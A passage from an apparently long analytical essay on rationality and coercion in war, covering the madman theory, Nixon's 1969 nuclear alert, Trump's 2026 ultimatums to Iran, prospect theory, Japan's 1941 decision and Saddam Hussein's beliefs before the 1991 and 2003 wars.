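If p is the chance that the challenger will not yield, standing firm is worth (1 − p) × 1 − p × 10, or 1 − 11p. Yielding is worth −1. The government therefore yields when 1 − 11p is less than −1. This happens when p is more than 2/11, or about 18 percent, so the government will give in even if it is almost 80 percent sure that the challenger is bluffing.

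The worse the collision would be, the less convincing the challenger has to be. If the government lost 100 instead of 10 by standing firm against an unyielding challenger, it would yield whenever the chance of facing one was above 2 in 101. This is why the idea appealed to nuclear strategists, who had to explain how anyone could believe a threat that would destroy the country that carried it out.

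### Why sane leaders copy madmen

A bluffer gains if the government mistakes him for someone who will not yield. Suppose that 10 of 200 leaders really will not yield, and that at first only these 10 rant and take wild risks. The government yields at once to any leader who behaves this way. Sane leaders notice, and 30 of them start doing the same. A ranting leader now has a 25 percent chance (10 in 40) of being genuine. This is still above the 18 percent threshold for yielding, so the government keeps yielding and the 30 bluffers get what they want.

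If 90 sane leaders rant, the chance that a ranting leader is genuine falls to 10 in 100. Standing firm is then worth −0.1 and yielding −1, so the government stops yielding. The imitators have to back down, and the 10 leaders who meant their threats end up at war. The pretence works only with fewer than 45 imitators, because at 45 the chance that a threat is genuine falls to 2 in 11.

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev met this kind of suspicion. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to accept changes that would end their military access to West Berlin. *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus 2019) shows that many Western officials had thought him emotional enough to start a war without calculating the consequences, and that the British wanted to make concessions. But by 1959 some Americans suspected he was acting. A State Department report called his mood swings strategic,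 and Vice President Richard Nixon came back from Moscow in July with the same impression. President Eisenhower stood firm, and Khrushchev dropped the ultimatum in September.

### Nixon's madman theory

Ten years later, Nixon also tried to seem irrational. He reportedly told his aide H. R. Haldeman that he wanted North Vietnam to believe he "might do anything to stop the war", and he called this the madman theory.

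Daniel Ellsberg, an economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, had worked out the logic in a 1959 lecture, "The Political Uses of Madness", and had presented his ideas to Henry Kissinger's seminar at Harvard. He described two ways for a blackmailer to be convincingly mad. The blackmailer can seem unpredictable, so that his victim thinks any action has at least a small chance of happening, or he can seem perfectly consistent but have abnormal payoffs, such as not minding what he would lose in a war. A leader of the second kind is thinly rational. Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant the lecture as a warning about America's adversaries, and he doubted that Nixon had got the idea from him.

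Nixon seems to have learned to use nuclear threats from Eisenhower, according to the National Security Archive's *The Movement and the "Madman"* (2023). Eisenhower believed that he had ended the Korean War in 1953 by letting China know, through India's prime minister, that he might use nuclear weapons. When State Department staff looked into this in 1965, they found no documents to support such a specific claim, so the success Nixon was copying may never have happened.

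In July 1969 Nixon warned North Vietnam, through a French intermediary, that he would resort to "any means necessary" if the Paris peace talks had produced no solution by 1 November. Kissinger, by then his national security adviser, oversaw plans to mine the port of Haiphong and bomb the North, and one planning paper included two options for using nuclear weapons on supply routes. The defense secretary, Melvin Laird, objected that the US could lose more than 100 aircraft in five days under the Joint Chiefs' version of the attack, and cited the CIA's view that a blockade would cause only temporary disruption. Nixon also worried about the huge antiwar demonstrations due in October and November. He cancelled the attack and ordered a secret nuclear alert instead.

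*Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002) reports that the alert kept American nuclear bombers at higher readiness for nearly three weeks in October, while warships manoeuvred from the Atlantic to the Sea of Japan. In the last days, bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew patrols over eastern Alaska. Haldeman wrote in his diary that Kissinger told him the purpose was to "jar" the Soviets and the North Vietnamese. Nixon hoped that Moscow would then press Hanoi to compromise.

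The Soviet navy noticed the American ships in the Gulf of Aden. But the National Security Archive knows of no Soviet source showing that the Soviets were aware of the alert as a whole, and concludes that the alert changed neither Moscow's policy on Vietnam nor Hanoi's position at the Paris peace talks. The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* suggests that the Soviets may not have noticed, may not have cared, or may have had less influence over Hanoi than Nixon thought.

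The design of the alert made it a poor signal. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969), the cable that started the alert, called for actions that the Soviets could detect but "should not be threatening". As in Fearon's model, a threat becomes believable when the sender does something a bluffer would be afraid to do. A cautious president could safely have ordered everything in the cable, so even a Soviet analyst who detected every action would have learned little about whether Nixon was mad.

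The commanders who carried out the alert also changed the signal it sent. *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, by Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri, finds that they resisted or ignored some orders and carried out others more vigorously than the White House had asked, depending on what suited their own services. The State Department's historians, quoted in FAS's *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*, say that the documents don't definitively explain the alert's purpose, and that Nixon may have wanted to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China. Soviet intelligence had little chance of guessing what the alert meant if American historians with access to the files cannot tell.

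One hint that Nixon did seem unstable to Moscow comes from We Are The Mighty, a military website, which quotes the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, as reporting Nixon's "growing emotionalism" after a meeting that month. The site counts this as a success for the madman theory but does not establish that the alert caused the impression. If Dobrynin did write this, Moscow thought Nixon was losing his self-control and still made no concessions. The 1 November deadline passed without an attack.

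### Leaders with a reputation for madness

Nixon is only one case, so McManus (2019), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, compared many leaders, using news reports to measure how mad each one seemed to others. Such reputations are rare. Of the leaders in office from 1986 to 2010, the press accused fewer than 8 percent of insanity even once, and fewer than 2 percent regularly, according to McManus's Good Authority article *Perhaps Putin thinks acting crazy is a good strategy*.

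McManus later found an error in the measure of military power used in *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2020). The error changed all the main regressions, and the published correction gives the right results. The first test uses 62,384 observations of one leader's conduct towards another to examine whether a reputation for madness deters other states from starting a dispute. Such a reputation instead made disputes more likely. Leaders with a slight reputation for madness were about 1.4 times as likely as others to become targets, and the effect of a strong reputation was much larger.

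The second test uses 759 disputes to measure whether targets resisted with military threats or force of their own. Targets were more likely to resist an initiator with a strong reputation for madness. A slight reputation made no significant difference overall, but it reduced resistance when the initiator had less than about 40 percent of the two countries' combined military capabilities. A reputation for madness therefore helped only when it was slight and the leader was militarily weak, whereas American presidents are militarily very strong.

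The result about deterrence is stronger than the result about resistance to strong reputations. It held in nearly all of McManus's checks, including one that compared only similar cases. The result about resistance depends on about 14 of the 759 disputes, and it disappears when McManus averages each leader's reputation over five or ten years. Conflict may also be partly the cause of a leader's reputation, since journalists are more likely to call a leader mad if he has been invading his neighbours. McManus used reports from the previous year and controlled for disputes the leader had recently started, but this may not fully correct the problem for a leader like Saddam Hussein, who appears in many of the most influential observations.

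### What happens after the target gives in

One explanation for these results is that compellence, like deterrence, works only if the target expects to be spared when it complies, and a madman is bad at giving this assurance.

In the game above, the government assumed that yielding would end the matter. Suppose instead that an unyielding challenger would still attack later half the time, and that the government would again lose 10 if he did. Yielding is then worth −1 − 5p instead of −1, and the government gives in only if p exceeds 1 in 3, rather than 2 in 11. If the challenger is more than 90 percent likely to attack after getting his way, the government should stand firm even if it is certain that he will not yield, because giving in carries its own loss and makes an attack only slightly less likely.

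McManus therefore separates leaders who seem mad about one issue from those who seem mad about everything. Chamberlain called Hitler "half mad" in September 1938, but after meeting him reported no signs of insanity. He was certain that Hitler would fight for the Sudetenland, and he believed, or at least hoped, that Hitler wanted only to unite the German people. Hitler encouraged this belief by telling him that the Sudetenland was his last territorial ambition in Europe, and Britain gave in. In March 1939 Hitler seized Prague. He was no less frightening than before, but concessions no longer seemed to satisfy him, and Britain promised to defend Poland.

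A leader who wants domination for its own sake has a strong incentive to hide it. In McManus's account, Hitler was trying to avoid a reputation for wanting this, but Saddam had one. British intelligence judged Saddam "by no means irrational" but driven to expand his power, and McManus argues that the Bush administration invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it believed his aims were limitless.

Great power can make the same problem worse, because a strong state can easily make further demands. In 2010 the political scientist Todd Sechser used this to explain why powerful states' threats often fail. McManus's correction only partly fits his explanation. Within disputes, a strong reputation for madness did more harm the more powerful the leader's country was. But in the test of whether leaders deter disputes, the harm was greater for weaker countries, which Sechser's explanation does not predict.

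### Bombing as a way to compel

A state that uses bombing to coerce another threatens to continue until the target gives in. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), Robert Pape examined more than 30 air campaigns. He distinguished punishment, which hurts civilians until their government gives up, from denial, which destroys the government's chance of winning on the battlefield. He found that denial sometimes worked and that punishment hardly ever did. Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter reached a similar conclusion in 2001 using statistical tests. Bombing was more likely to succeed when the target's forces were vulnerable to it, but making civilians more vulnerable did not help.

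The bargaining model suggests that punishment works worst against the people who care most about what they are fighting for. If state B has a 40 percent chance of winning and expects war losses worth 0.1 of the territory, it will accept 0.3 of the territory. Bombing its cities so that those losses double lowers its minimum to 0.2. But if B values the territory ten times as much, the same bombing lowers its minimum only from 0.39 to 0.38. Bombing that halves B's chance of winning lowers its minimum by 0.2 in both cases.

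Pape's clearest comparison is between two American bombing campaigns against North Vietnam that had different results. From 1965 to 1968, Lyndon Johnson bombed the North's transport, fuel stores and industry, but it kept sending men south. Its forces in the South were fighting mostly as guerrillas and needed few outside supplies, so the bombing could not stop them. In the spring of 1972, the North invaded the South with tanks and regular divisions, which used a lot of fuel and ammunition. Richard Nixon bombed the supply routes and mined Haiphong, the invasion stalled, and by October the North had dropped its demand that the South's president be removed before a ceasefire. After the talks broke down, Nixon bombed Hanoi and Haiphong heavily in December, and the two sides signed an agreement in January 1973.

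The agreement was close to the October draft, so the December bombing did little to improve the terms, although it may have brought Hanoi back to negotiations. Nixon had also lowered his demands. In 1969 he had wanted both sides to withdraw from the South, but the agreement let North Vietnamese troops stay while the Americans left. Hanoi was therefore giving in to a much smaller demand, and it could believe the United States' offer of relief because American voters badly wanted their troops home.

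Like studies of deterrence, Pape's cases may understate how well threats work, because they leave out governments that gave in to the threat alone and so were never bombed.

### Trump's deadlines for Iran

Donald Trump has long praised unpredictability in foreign policy. In 2018 he joked that the risk of dealing with a madman was the North Korean leader's problem, not his. Since the summer of 2026, he has repeatedly threatened Iran with heavier attacks and then held back.

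On 11 June, after American and Iranian forces had attacked each other for two days, Trump called off his latest threats and cited progress in the talks, according to the Irish Examiner's *Donald Trump calls off latest threats to strike Iran* (2026). The memorandum that followed gave the two sides 60 days to reach a final deal. If they failed, he said, "we will do things that won't make them happy" (IANS's *Trump gives Iran 60-day ultimatum for nuclear deal*, 2026). In July, with the Strait of Hormuz closed and American forces bombing again, he threatened Iran's power plants but declined to set a deadline before striking its bridges, as the Deccan Chronicle's *They Better Behave* (2026) reports.

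On 3 August Trump said that he had just called off "the biggest attack since World War II" and that new talks were Iran's last chance. The JC Post's *President Trump warns Iran of 'last chance' to sign a deal* (2026) notes that he had done this before. The 60-day deadline expired two weeks later with the strait, the sanctions and the nuclear programme all still in dispute (Stephen N R, *Trump's 60-day Iran deadline expires. The war goes on*, 2026). A companion article, *Iran 60-day deadline has passed. What does Trump do now?*, listed his options as more economic pressure, escalation or a return to negotiations. The ultimatum had bound him very little, since he still had all three options.

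In late November Trump was threatening to renew the war again. Margalit, in *תורת המשחקים*, a column on game theory in the Israeli newspaper Maariv, warned that the run of ultimatums and postponements might produce the opposite of what Trump wanted. Bayes's rule shows how that could happen. Suppose Iran's leaders initially think there is a 60 percent chance that Trump is serious. Suppose they also believe that a serious president would postpone an attack half the time, for instance because talks look promising, and that a bluffer would always postpone. After one postponement, they should lower their estimate to 43 percent, after two to 27 percent, and after three to 16 percent, which is below the 18 percent threshold at which the government in the game of chicken stops yielding.

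But Trump does not always bluff. He bombed Iran in 2025, went to war with it in February 2026 and bombed it again in July. His reasons for holding back in August may also have been sound. The Associated Press report in the JC Post mentions shrinking stocks of munitions and a war that was unpopular with voters before the November elections, and says that Iran was betting it could outlast him. Iran's leaders could make that bet without thinking he was bluffing, as long as they thought a long war would become too damaging for him.

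Their decision also depends on what they expect if they comply. Suppose they count a massive attack as a loss of 10, and they put its chance at 60 percent if they keep the strait closed and 50 percent if they reopen it, because they believe the Americans attack during negotiations. Reopening then reduces their expected loss by only 1. A more terrifying threat that raised the chance of attack with the strait closed to 70 percent would increase that reduction to 2. A believable promise that lowered the chance of attack with the strait open to 10 percent would increase it to 5.

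A postponement could help to build such a promise if it clearly followed a concession, but the August pause did not. Trump said that Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Iran itself had asked for it, but ANI's *Trump: Iran's 'Last Chance' as US Pauses Strike* (2026) reports that Iran's spokesman denied any talks with Washington, direct or indirect. Unless Iran had offered something in private, it received relief without complying. In July, however, Iran had kept the strait closed while it was being bombed, so doubts about whether Trump will use force cannot fully explain its refusal. Its leaders may still doubt that he would order an attack as large as the one he described.

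## Mistaken beliefs and attitudes to risk

If Trump was ready to order the attack he described in August, Iran's leaders were wrong to doubt him. Whether such a mistake is irrational depends on what evidence a leader had and how he used it.

### Error, self-deception and unusual goals

Suppose most members of a cabinet would go to war only if the chance of winning were at least 30 percent, and the true chance is 10 percent. The foreign minister votes to attack because he thinks the chance is 60 percent. The enemy has hidden half its army, and every report he has seen leaves that half out. The army chief also thinks the chance is 60 percent, but his staff counted the whole enemy army, and he made them recount until they reached a smaller number. The admiral accepts that the chance is 10 percent and votes to attack because he would rather lose a war than give way.

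All three votes are compatible with thin rationality, and only the army chief clearly fails Elster's broad test of beliefs. An observer could tell the three apart by showing each man the full count of the enemy's army. The foreign minister would change his vote, the admiral would learn nothing new, and the army chief would find some reason to reject the count.

Real leaders are harder to classify. The army chief may be overestimating his chances of winning because he can't bear to retreat. Psychologists call this motivated bias. He then partly shares the admiral's goal, but hides it from himself by believing he will win.

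### Jervis on misperception

The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote the standard work on such errors, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He argued that leaders interpret new information to fit what they already believe, often without noticing. They tend to see another government as more unified and calculating than it is, so they mistake accidents and quarrels between ministries for a plan. They overestimate how far other states' actions are aimed at them. Because they know their own intentions are defensive, they assume that their rivals know it too. They therefore take a rival's alarm as a sign of hostility.

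People can reason correctly when they interpret evidence in the light of earlier beliefs, even if they end up disagreeing. Suppose a neighbour moves troops to the border, which it would do 90 percent of the time if it planned to attack and 30 percent of the time if it did not. By Bayes's rule, an officer who had thought an attack 50 percent likely should now think it 75 percent likely, while one who had thought it 10 percent likely should now think it 25 percent likely.

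The rule does forbid counting every possible observation as support for the same belief. If seeing troops at the border raises an officer's estimate of the chance of attack, seeing a quiet border must lower it. He may suspect that a quiet border is a trick, as Israel would have done well to suspect in 2023, but if his estimate would rise whatever the neighbour did, he is no longer learning from evidence.

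### Mercer's objection

Political scientists have mostly used psychology as Jervis did, to explain why leaders get things wrong. In *Rationality and Psychology in International Politics*, Mercer (2005) objects that this approach treats good judgement as if it needed no psychological explanation. A theorist who says that leaders respond to incentives already assumes something about their minds, because nobody can tell what counts as an incentive without knowing what a person wants and believes. In Mercer's example, some students who get a very low pass work harder, some blame the exam, and some celebrate.

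Mercer also distinguishes how a person decides from how good the result is. People make many good decisions by habit, emotion or rules of thumb that violate rational choice theory. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients whose brain injuries had dulled their emotions but left their intelligence intact. They could analyse a choice at length, yet made ruinous decisions about money and work. So a leader who was angry or relied on a hunch was not necessarily mistaken.

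Errors are also hard to identify outside a laboratory. Psychologists can tell when people misjudge the odds of a coin toss because the correct answer is known. Mercer points out that an analyst studying a war has to show both that the leader was wrong and which of a dozen proposed biases caused the error. An analyst who starts from a disaster and looks for a bias will nearly always find one.

In the early 1960s, the political scientist Sidney Verba argued that researchers should add psychology to a rational model only if doing so explains more, and that they should state the conditions under which a psychological bias will matter (summarised in Kahler 1998, *Rationality in International Relations*). Verba also doubted that findings from laboratories and clinics would apply to governments. Mercer would not accept the rational model as the automatic starting point, but it is fair to ask researchers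 to state the conditions, and the best-known psychological theory of risk is an attempt to do so.

### Gambling to avoid a loss

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory, an account of how people choose between gambles. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, often what they have now, rather than by what it leaves them with. A loss hurts more than a gain of the same size pleases, which is called loss aversion. Each extra unit of gain or loss also matters less than the one before, so losing 100 hurts less than twice as much as losing 50. This makes people cautious when they stand to gain and willing to gamble when they stand to lose.

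Tversky and Kahneman later estimated the size of these effects. For a typical person in their experiments, a gain of x had a value of x to the power 0.88, and a loss of x had a value of

−2.25 × x^0.88

Suppose a leader can accept a settlement that loses 50 square miles for certain, or fight a war with an even chance of losing 105 square miles or nothing. The war loses 52.5 square miles on average, so it is the worse choice for anyone who simply wants to keep as much land as possible. But the settlement has a value of about −70.4, while the war has a value of half of −135.2, or about −67.6. The leader therefore fights. He would do so even if defeat would lose him 109 square miles. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, mainly by giving small ones too much weight, which this calculation leaves out.)

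Loss aversion doesn't affect that decision, because the 2.25 multiplies both options equally. It matters when a leader could either gain or lose territory. An even chance of winning or losing 100 square miles is worth about −36 to him, so he turns it down. He would accept an even chance of losing 100 only if he could win at least about 250. A leader whose choices fit prospect theory is therefore reluctant to start a war for new territory but may take a bad gamble to keep what he has.

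A leader can be willing to gamble and still be thinly rational. The risk-acceptant leader in Fearon's model also liked bad gambles, and his preferences were consistent. The leader in this example violates thin rationality because his choice changes when only his reference point moves. Suppose he conquered those 105 square miles last month and still thinks of them as winnings. He now sees the settlement as a gain of 55, worth about 34.0, and the war as an even chance of gaining 105 or nothing, worth about 30.0. He accepts the settlement, although the land and the odds are the same as before.

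People do reverse their choices in this way. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they told one group that a programme would save 200 for certain, 72 percent chose it over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they told another group that 400 would die for certain under the same programme, 78 percent preferred the gamble.

### Where a leader's reference point lies

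In the disease experiment, the researchers set the reference point by choosing their words. A president's reference point may be his position today, what his country held before a defeat, or what he promised voters. If an analyst infers from a president's gamble that he must have felt he was losing, the theory can explain any decision, just as an analyst who is free to choose an actor's goals can call any act rational.

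Schenoni and colleagues argued that Argentina's junta took risks over the Falklands because it was trying to recover what the country had lost. But Britain had held the islands for 149 years. If the officers' reference point was the present, taking the islands would have been a gain, and prospect theory would have predicted caution. To use the theory fairly, a researcher has to establish from documents written before the invasion that the officers already thought of the islands as a loss. Argentina's long-standing claim makes that plausible, but earlier generations of officers had shared the claim without invading.

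The political scientist Jack Levy suggested that people get used to gains faster than to losses. If so, a state that seizes a province soon sees it as its own, while the state that lost it still sees it as stolen. Any division of the province then looks like a loss to both sides, and both may gamble to avoid it. This prediction is useful because it depends on when the province was seized, which historians can establish without having to infer anyone's feelings.

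### Japan's choice in 1941

Japan's decision to attack the United States suits prospect theory well, because its leaders described it beforehand as a choice between gradual decline and a dangerous gamble. According to Record, the American embargo cut off 80 percent of the oil Japan required. Military planners estimated that the country's reserves would last two years at most. In September, Admiral Nagano compared Japan to a sick man who would slowly weaken without an operation, though the operation might kill him. General Hideki Tojo, by then prime minister, told a conference before the Emperor on 5 November that in two years Japan would have no petroleum for military use, and that he feared it would become a third-class nation if it sat still. The economic historian Kuniaki Makino has used prospect theory to explain why leaders who expected to lose a long war chose it over a slow decline.

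Tojo's reference point also fits Levy's suggestion. He argued in October that giving in to the Americans would throw away the results of the war in China and endanger Japan's hold on Manchuria and Korea. Japan had seized Manchuria only ten years earlier and most of its Chinese territory within the previous four, yet Tojo already treated these conquests as things Japan could not bear to lose.

Japan had also been more careful when it stood to gain. In the summer of 1940, Germany had just conquered the Netherlands and France and was threatening Britain, so Europe's colonies in South-East Asia were poorly defended. Japan bargained with the Dutch for oil and moved troops into northern Indochina, but it did not attack the Dutch East Indies. It attacked in December 1941, when its opponents were better prepared.

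Expected utility theory can explain the same change without any shift in how the leaders felt about risk. In 1940 Japan could still buy American oil, and an attack would have put that supply at risk. After the embargo of July 1941, it had no such supply to lose. Suppose peace was worth 0.5 to Japan in 1940 and 0.1 after the embargo, while war was worth 0.3 in 1940 and 0.2 in 1941 because the odds had got worse. A leader who chooses the option with the higher value keeps the peace in 1940 and fights in 1941. The documents show that Japan's leaders talked like people facing a loss, but they don't show that the leaders would have chosen differently if somebody had described the same outcomes as gains.

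Sagan's view that the decision was rational rests on this comparison of bad options. Record collects opposing views. The French thinker Raymond Aron called the decision a senseless bet, because Japan could avoid defeat only if the Americans were too lazy or cowardly to fight. Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the intelligence failure at Pearl Harbor, thought Japan's least realistic assumption was that the United States would accept the loss of its power in the Far East after a short struggle. The strategist Edward Luttwak argued that Japan's best move after Pearl Harbor would have been to ask for peace at once, while it could still offer to give up years of resistance in return for concessions.

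Aron and Wohlstetter criticise Japan's beliefs. Sagan's test does not require sound beliefs, so they can be right without refuting him. Their criticism is strong because some Japanese leaders did not share the mistake. In October 1940 Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the commander of the fleet, predicted that Tokyo would burn to the ground three times. About two months before Pearl Harbor, he forecast a war of several years in which Japan would run out of material and could not replace its ships. "We must not start a war with so little chance of success," he wrote. Yamamoto's beliefs were sound, but he did not decide whether to fight, and he then led the fleet that started the war.

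Japan's detailed oil forecasts in 1941 rested on a careless estimate of shipping losses. At the November conference, the head of the government's Planning Board estimated that if Japan captured the wells of the Dutch East Indies, its surplus of oil would fall to 150,000 kilolitres after two years of war and then begin to recover. The oil had to reach Japan by sea, and the planners expected to lose at most about a million tons of merchant shipping a year. In 1944 Japan lost nearly four million, mostly to American submarines, and much of the captured oil never arrived. The leaders could not have known that figure in 1941, but they had an obvious reason to ask what would happen if losses were double the estimate, and they went ahead with almost no margin for error.

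The Japanese leaders' plan for ending the war depended even more on hope. In a policy paper of 15 November, they assumed that Germany and Italy would help to defeat Britain and that the United States would then lose the will to continue. Japan had no control over either event. The leaders had more reason to test these assumptions than any of their others, but they left them largely unexamined.

### What Saddam Hussein expected in Kuwait

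Historians know far more about the private beliefs of Iraq's ruler Saddam Hussein than about those of most dictators, because he recorded many of his meetings. American troops captured the tapes and many documents in 2003, and the Pentagon digitised about 580,000 files, according to War on the Rocks.

Saddam invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Iraq owed about $80 billion after its war with Iran, and Kuwait was pumping more oil than its quota allowed, which lowered the price of Iraq's main export. Chardell (2023), in *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered*, argues from Iraqi records that fear mattered more than the usual explanation, a desire for Kuwait's oil. Saddam expected the decline of the Soviet Union to leave the United States unchecked for about five years, until Japan and Europe restored the balance. He believed that the Americans and Israel would use this time to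 weaken his regime, and by the summer he had decided that Kuwait's overproduction was part of the plot. That autumn he told a visitor that the battle was "broader than Kuwait".

No such plot existed, but parts of the belief were reasonable. Israel had bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the Reagan administration had secretly sold weapons to Iran while Iraq was fighting it. Saddam also believed that Jews controlled American policy, an antisemitic theory that let him interpret even friendly American gestures as deception. In July 1990 Kuwait agreed to return to its oil quota, which was at least slight evidence against a conspiracy. The Iraqis suspected Kuwait would soon break its word, so the concession did not reassure them.

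Saddam also thought he could keep Kuwait. *Logics of War* (Weisiger 2013) attributes this to three beliefs: that the Americans would not fight for Kuwait, that Saudi Arabia would not give them bases, and that heavy casualties would make the Americans stop if they did fight. He had some evidence for each. The United States had left Lebanon after a bomb killed 241 of its servicemen in 1983, and American diplomats had treated Iraq gently in the hope of moderating it. A week before the invasion, Saddam told the American ambassador that "yours is a society which cannot accept 10,000 dead in one battle." However, the Saudis invited American troops within five days of the invasion.

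Other evidence suggests that Saddam did expect a strong response. *Saddam Hussein and the US Origins of the First Gulf War* argues from the captured records that he knew the United States would react quickly and forcefully. According to the Washington Institute, he thought the Americans might use nuclear weapons even if Iraq did not use its chemical ones, and his government practised evacuating parts of Baghdad. He reportedly occupied all of Kuwait partly so that its government could not invite the Americans in, which makes sense only if he thought they might want to come. These findings conflict with the idea that he thought Washington would do nothing, but not with Weisiger's point about casualties, because a ruler can expect his enemy to bomb him and still doubt that it will accept thousands of deaths on the ground.

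Saddam's doubts about American endurance were wrong but not absurd. Many American politicians predicted heavy casualties, and the former secretary of state Cyrus Vance warned of "a bitter and bloody war". Weisiger notes that President George H. W. Bush was willing to fight even without the support of Congress but could not prove it beforehand, which is an example of Fearon's problem of private information. Once the ground war had shown how weak the Iraqi army was, Saddam quickly accepted terms much worse than those he had refused in January. This suggests that he had held out because of a mistaken forecast rather than a wish to fight whatever the consequences.

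On a tape from January 1991, Saddam orders his commanders to have germ and chemical weapons ready to fire at Riyadh, Jeddah and the cities of Israel, and says that Iraq will never lower its head "even if we have to destroy everybody". But he also arranges for somebody else to give the order if he can no longer be heard, which suggests the weapons were a last resort in case the enemy killed him. He fired only conventional missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. According to Maclean's review of *The Saddam Tapes*, he had told his inner circle during the war with Iran that threatening to bomb someone could be more valuable than doing it.

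*The Mother of All Battles* (Woods, Palkki and Stout, 2012) quotes Saddam as saying in 1993 that the war he had lost "was beneficial for us". If he valued standing up to a superpower and surviving, he had achieved something he wanted. But a defeated leader has an obvious motive to decide afterwards that he had wanted something else, so his 1993 remark is poor evidence of his goals in 1990.

### Whom Saddam feared before 2003

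After the American invasion of 2003, a team under the weapons inspector Charles Duelfer interviewed Saddam and captured Iraqi officials. *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the team's 2004 report, concludes that Iraq's weapons of mass destruction had essentially been gone since 1991, and that Saddam wanted to rebuild them once United Nations sanctions ended. He regarded Iran as his main enemy. He considered a full American invasion the most dangerous threat but thought it very unlikely. He expected nothing worse than the four days of American and British bombing in December 1998, and he overestimated how far Russia, France and China would protect him.

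Saddam Hussein therefore had a reason to keep other states uncertain about his weapons. According to RFE/RL, Duelfer's inspectors found that he meant this ambiguity mainly to deter Iran, and that many senior Iraqi officers did not know until late 2002 whether Iraq had such weapons.

Suppose Saddam thinks that at most one enemy will attack. If he stays vague about whether he has weapons, he puts the chance of an Iranian attack at 5 percent and of an American invasion at 3 percent, for a total of 8 percent. If he proves that he has none, the American risk falls to 1 percent but the Iranian risk rises to 20 percent, for a total of 21 percent. He should therefore stay vague. Now suppose that by early 2003 the actual chance of an American invasion is 90 percent if he stays vague and 50 percent if he proves his case, while the Iranian risks are unchanged. The totals are then 95 percent and 70 percent,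 so he should do everything he can to prove that he has no weapons. His goal is survival in both situations, and he makes the wrong choice only if he fails to notice that the American threat has changed.

Saddam had made it hard for himself to notice. Duelfer's team found that he discouraged dissent and relied increasingly on relatives, and that his son Qusay exaggerated good military news. In late 2002 Qusay told him that Iraq was ten times more powerful than in 1991. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the minister in charge of military industry, replied that it was a hundred times weaker. Saddam did not respond. A ruler who frightens people into flattering him may reason well from what they tell him, but he is responsible for making their reports worthless. Like the army chief discussed earlier, he fails Elster's broad test.

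Much of this evidence comes from prisoners who feared prosecution and had good reason to blame Saddam for everything. For example, the exchange about Iraq's strength comes from Huwaysh, whose account presents him as the one who was honest. The team checked what it could against captured documents, but it had no recordings of many of the private conversations.

Even if Saddam had read the danger correctly, he might not have been able to escape it. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) points out in *Cheater's Dilemma* that both revealing more about past programmes and continuing to deny them made an end to sanctions less likely. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many weapons without keeping proof. When it handed over a large collection of hidden documents in 1995, the inspectors reasonably concluded that it might be hiding more, and by 2002 its true statements were hard to tell from lies.

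### Lake's two cheers for bargaining theory

In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), the political scientist David Lake uses the 2003 war to test Fearon's theory. He credits it with identifying a real commitment problem: Iraq could not convincingly promise never to build the weapons. But he argues that both governments could have learned more than they did and instead formed "self-deluding beliefs", so he does not think private information was an important obstacle. The standard model also has only two players, while Saddam was sending signals to Iran and to rebellious Iraqis as well as to Washington. Lake adds that the theory ignores domestic interest groups and the cost of governing a conquered country. He concludes that the study of war needs a new behavioural theory, one that starts from how people actually think.

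Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, reply that a rational model is enough to explain the war. In their model, war can happen because one state cannot tell whether another is secretly arming. If the first state expects to lose little in a preventive war, waiting to find out is too dangerous. They argue that Saddam's messages to several audiences cannot have caused the war, because he had been addressing the same ones for more than a decade. They also argue that it was not irrational for him to doubt American threats, since states often exaggerate their resolve. He hoped that Russia or France would stop the invasion or that casualties would turn the American public against it, a plan they call risky but not irrational.

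Lake answered that this does not explain why Saddam did not convincingly prove that he had no weapons of mass destruction. By the autumn of 2002 the Americans clearly intended to invade, so he had every reason to prove it.

The point about audiences is weaker than it seems, because a constant cause can have a new effect when conditions change. In the example above, Saddam's audiences stay the same while the American threat grows, and a policy that used to protect him becomes disastrous. Debs and Monteiro are more convincing when they say that none of this requires abandoning rational models, since a game can have three players. Braut-Hegghammer's argument also resolves part of Lake's puzzle, because telling the truth might not have worked.

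A bargaining model can include Saddam's slowness to see the danger but still does not explain it, because the model takes each side's starting beliefs as given. Lake's main complaint is about where those beliefs came from. That complaint counts against the broad rationality of the people involved, but not against their thin rationality. Lake has not given up on the approach; *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) still describes war as a failure of bargaining.

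### Testing politicians and officials

Most of the evidence for biases such as loss aversion comes from students and other volunteers, but Sheffer, Loewen and three colleagues tested politicians in *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018). They gave the same decision problems to roughly 400 sitting legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to ordinary citizens. The politicians were at least as prone to the standard errors, even though they have practice at making hard decisions and voters may vote out the worst of them. They were more likely than citizens to keep funding a failing project because they had already spent money on it, and more likely to favour an option when it was presented as the existing policy. Their willingness to take risks also depended strongly on whether the problem described gains or losses, as prospect theory predicts.

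The choices were hypothetical, and a legislator who would continue a failing project in a questionnaire might reconsider with advisers present. But continuing to spend because of past spending is familiar from real wars, and these results make it harder to argue that experienced politicians have learned to avoid it.

In 2013, Emilie Hafner-Burton, Alex Hughes and David Victor reviewed research on experienced decision-makers. They argued that experts tend to be better at anticipating an opponent's moves, but also rely on habits that worked before and can be overconfident. In an experiment outside politics, Michael Haigh and John List compared 54 professional traders in Chicago with 64 students, and the traders' bets showed more of the caution that loss aversion produces.

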